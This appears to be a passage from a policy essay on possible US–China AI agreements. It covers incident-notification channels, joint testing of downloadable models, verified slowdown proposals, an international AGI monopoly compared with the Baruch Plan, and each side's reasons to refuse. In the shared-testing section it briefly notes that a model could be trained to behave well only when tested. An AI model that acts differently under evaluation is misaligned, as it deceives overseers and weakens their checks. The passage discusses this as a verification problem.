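Rivals can most easily agree to notify each other of incidents. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. That September, it and other governments signed a convention that requires early notice of nuclear accidents. For AI, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the United States and China would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

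His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks that any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The distinction would matter because a government could attack its rival on purpose and then use the channel to call the attack an accident. Regular contact between technical staff would make such a lie harder to sustain. The channel would also need rules to protect secrets, since an honest report reveals something about what a country's AI can do. Paul Triolo, the China specialist, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on such rules.

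Shared testing could start with models that anyone can download. American and Chinese experts could test Kimi K3, for example, and find out whether they agree on what counts as dangerous, without either government revealing secrets. Closed models are harder to test because a developer could submit a weaker version or train a model to behave well in the test. A good test for help with biological weapons also shows the testers what such help looks like.

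Supporters of a verified slowdown want to limit the speed of development itself. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps, according to the Indian news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint unstable. Evaluators inside the companies would reduce that secrecy, but only between companies that accept them. Nobody has proposed evaluators whom both the Pentagon and the Chinese army would let in.

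*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed by computer scientists, proposes starting with the tools that a slowdown would need. This order is sensible because governments could build and test ways of monitoring chips before deciding whether to limit anything, and would lose little if they never reached an agreement.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, goes further by considering how American–Chinese cooperation might last. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the plan would enforce cooperation through the threat to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. This threat has the same weaknesses as other forms of deterrence by sabotage. It would also complicate inspection, because a rival could use a list of a country's data centres to choose targets.

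### An international monopoly

The most ambitious proposals would put the most powerful AI under a single international body. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes that only one institution be allowed to develop advanced AI and that its members ban such work everywhere else.

This resembles the Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. The reasoning, which also applies to data centres, was that inspectors could not reliably tell whether a nationally owned plant was doing peaceful work or weapons work, but if national ownership was itself banned, anyone could recognise a violation.

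The plan failed because the two sides disagreed over who should take the first risk. The United States would have kept its bombs until controls were working, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto because the Americans had far more friends in the United Nations. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb the previous August, so he may have rejected any plan that would have stopped it.

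The order of steps in an AI agreement would be just as difficult to settle. The United States has better models and more chips, so China would probably demand access to them before accepting inspections, while the United States would want the inspections first. Private companies would also have to give up their most valuable work. Whoever controlled the international body would hold the concentrated power that many opponents of a race fear, with no outside rival to check it.

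### Why Beijing might refuse to slow down

The Chinese government has not agreed to slow AI development, and its plans suggest it does not intend to. China is behind in both models and chips, so a freeze would leave it in second place. Chinese commentators also distrust American motives. In July, they said that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway (Asia Times, 2026). The American chip rule of November will have strengthened that suspicion.

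A slowdown that limited only the largest training runs need not stop China from doing what its leaders say they want most. Hospitals and factories could still adopt existing models, which is the goal of China's "AI Plus" policy. They would need chips to run these models, so China would want a guarantee that the limit would not become another export control.

Another answer comes from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader pauses while the laggard keeps going. China could close the gap more easily in such a slowdown than in a race. Chinese leaders also have their own reasons to fear AI that nobody can control, since the Communist Party insists on control and would not want to share power with a machine.

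### Why Washington might refuse

Washington fears that China will catch up, the same prospect that would attract Beijing to an agreement. Bessent has said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). When he announced the understanding on military AI, he also argued that America's technological lead was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

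Trump's position is unclear. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but he told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. Others in Washington are also divided. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

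American sceptics mainly fear that China would cheat. Its record gives them some reason to, and the smuggling estimates show how much compute could already be hidden. But the United States would enter an agreement with about seven times as much compute as China and a lead of six to nine months. If inspectors could discover a large secret project within three months, the United States would probably still be ahead when it resumed work. This argument applies only to large projects and would weaken each year as algorithms improved, so an agreement would need a set date for both governments to review it.

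China could also catch up while honoring an agreement, and better inspections would not prevent that. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can produce, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Americans who want to stay ahead no matter what therefore have a consistent reason to reject a slowdown. Those who want a lead mainly to make AI safe have much less reason to reject one, since a joint slowdown would give them the time the lead was supposed to provide.

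The 1972 missile agreement is a possible model for a bargain over AI. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based missile launchers and the United States 1,054, because the Americans were ahead in bombers and in putting several warheads on a missile. An AI agreement could likewise leave the United States with more compute and give China reliable access to chips for ordinary use in return for inspections. Both governments would have to defend the unequal terms at home. The US Senate approved the missile agreement, but Congress asked that any later treaty give the two countries equal numbers.
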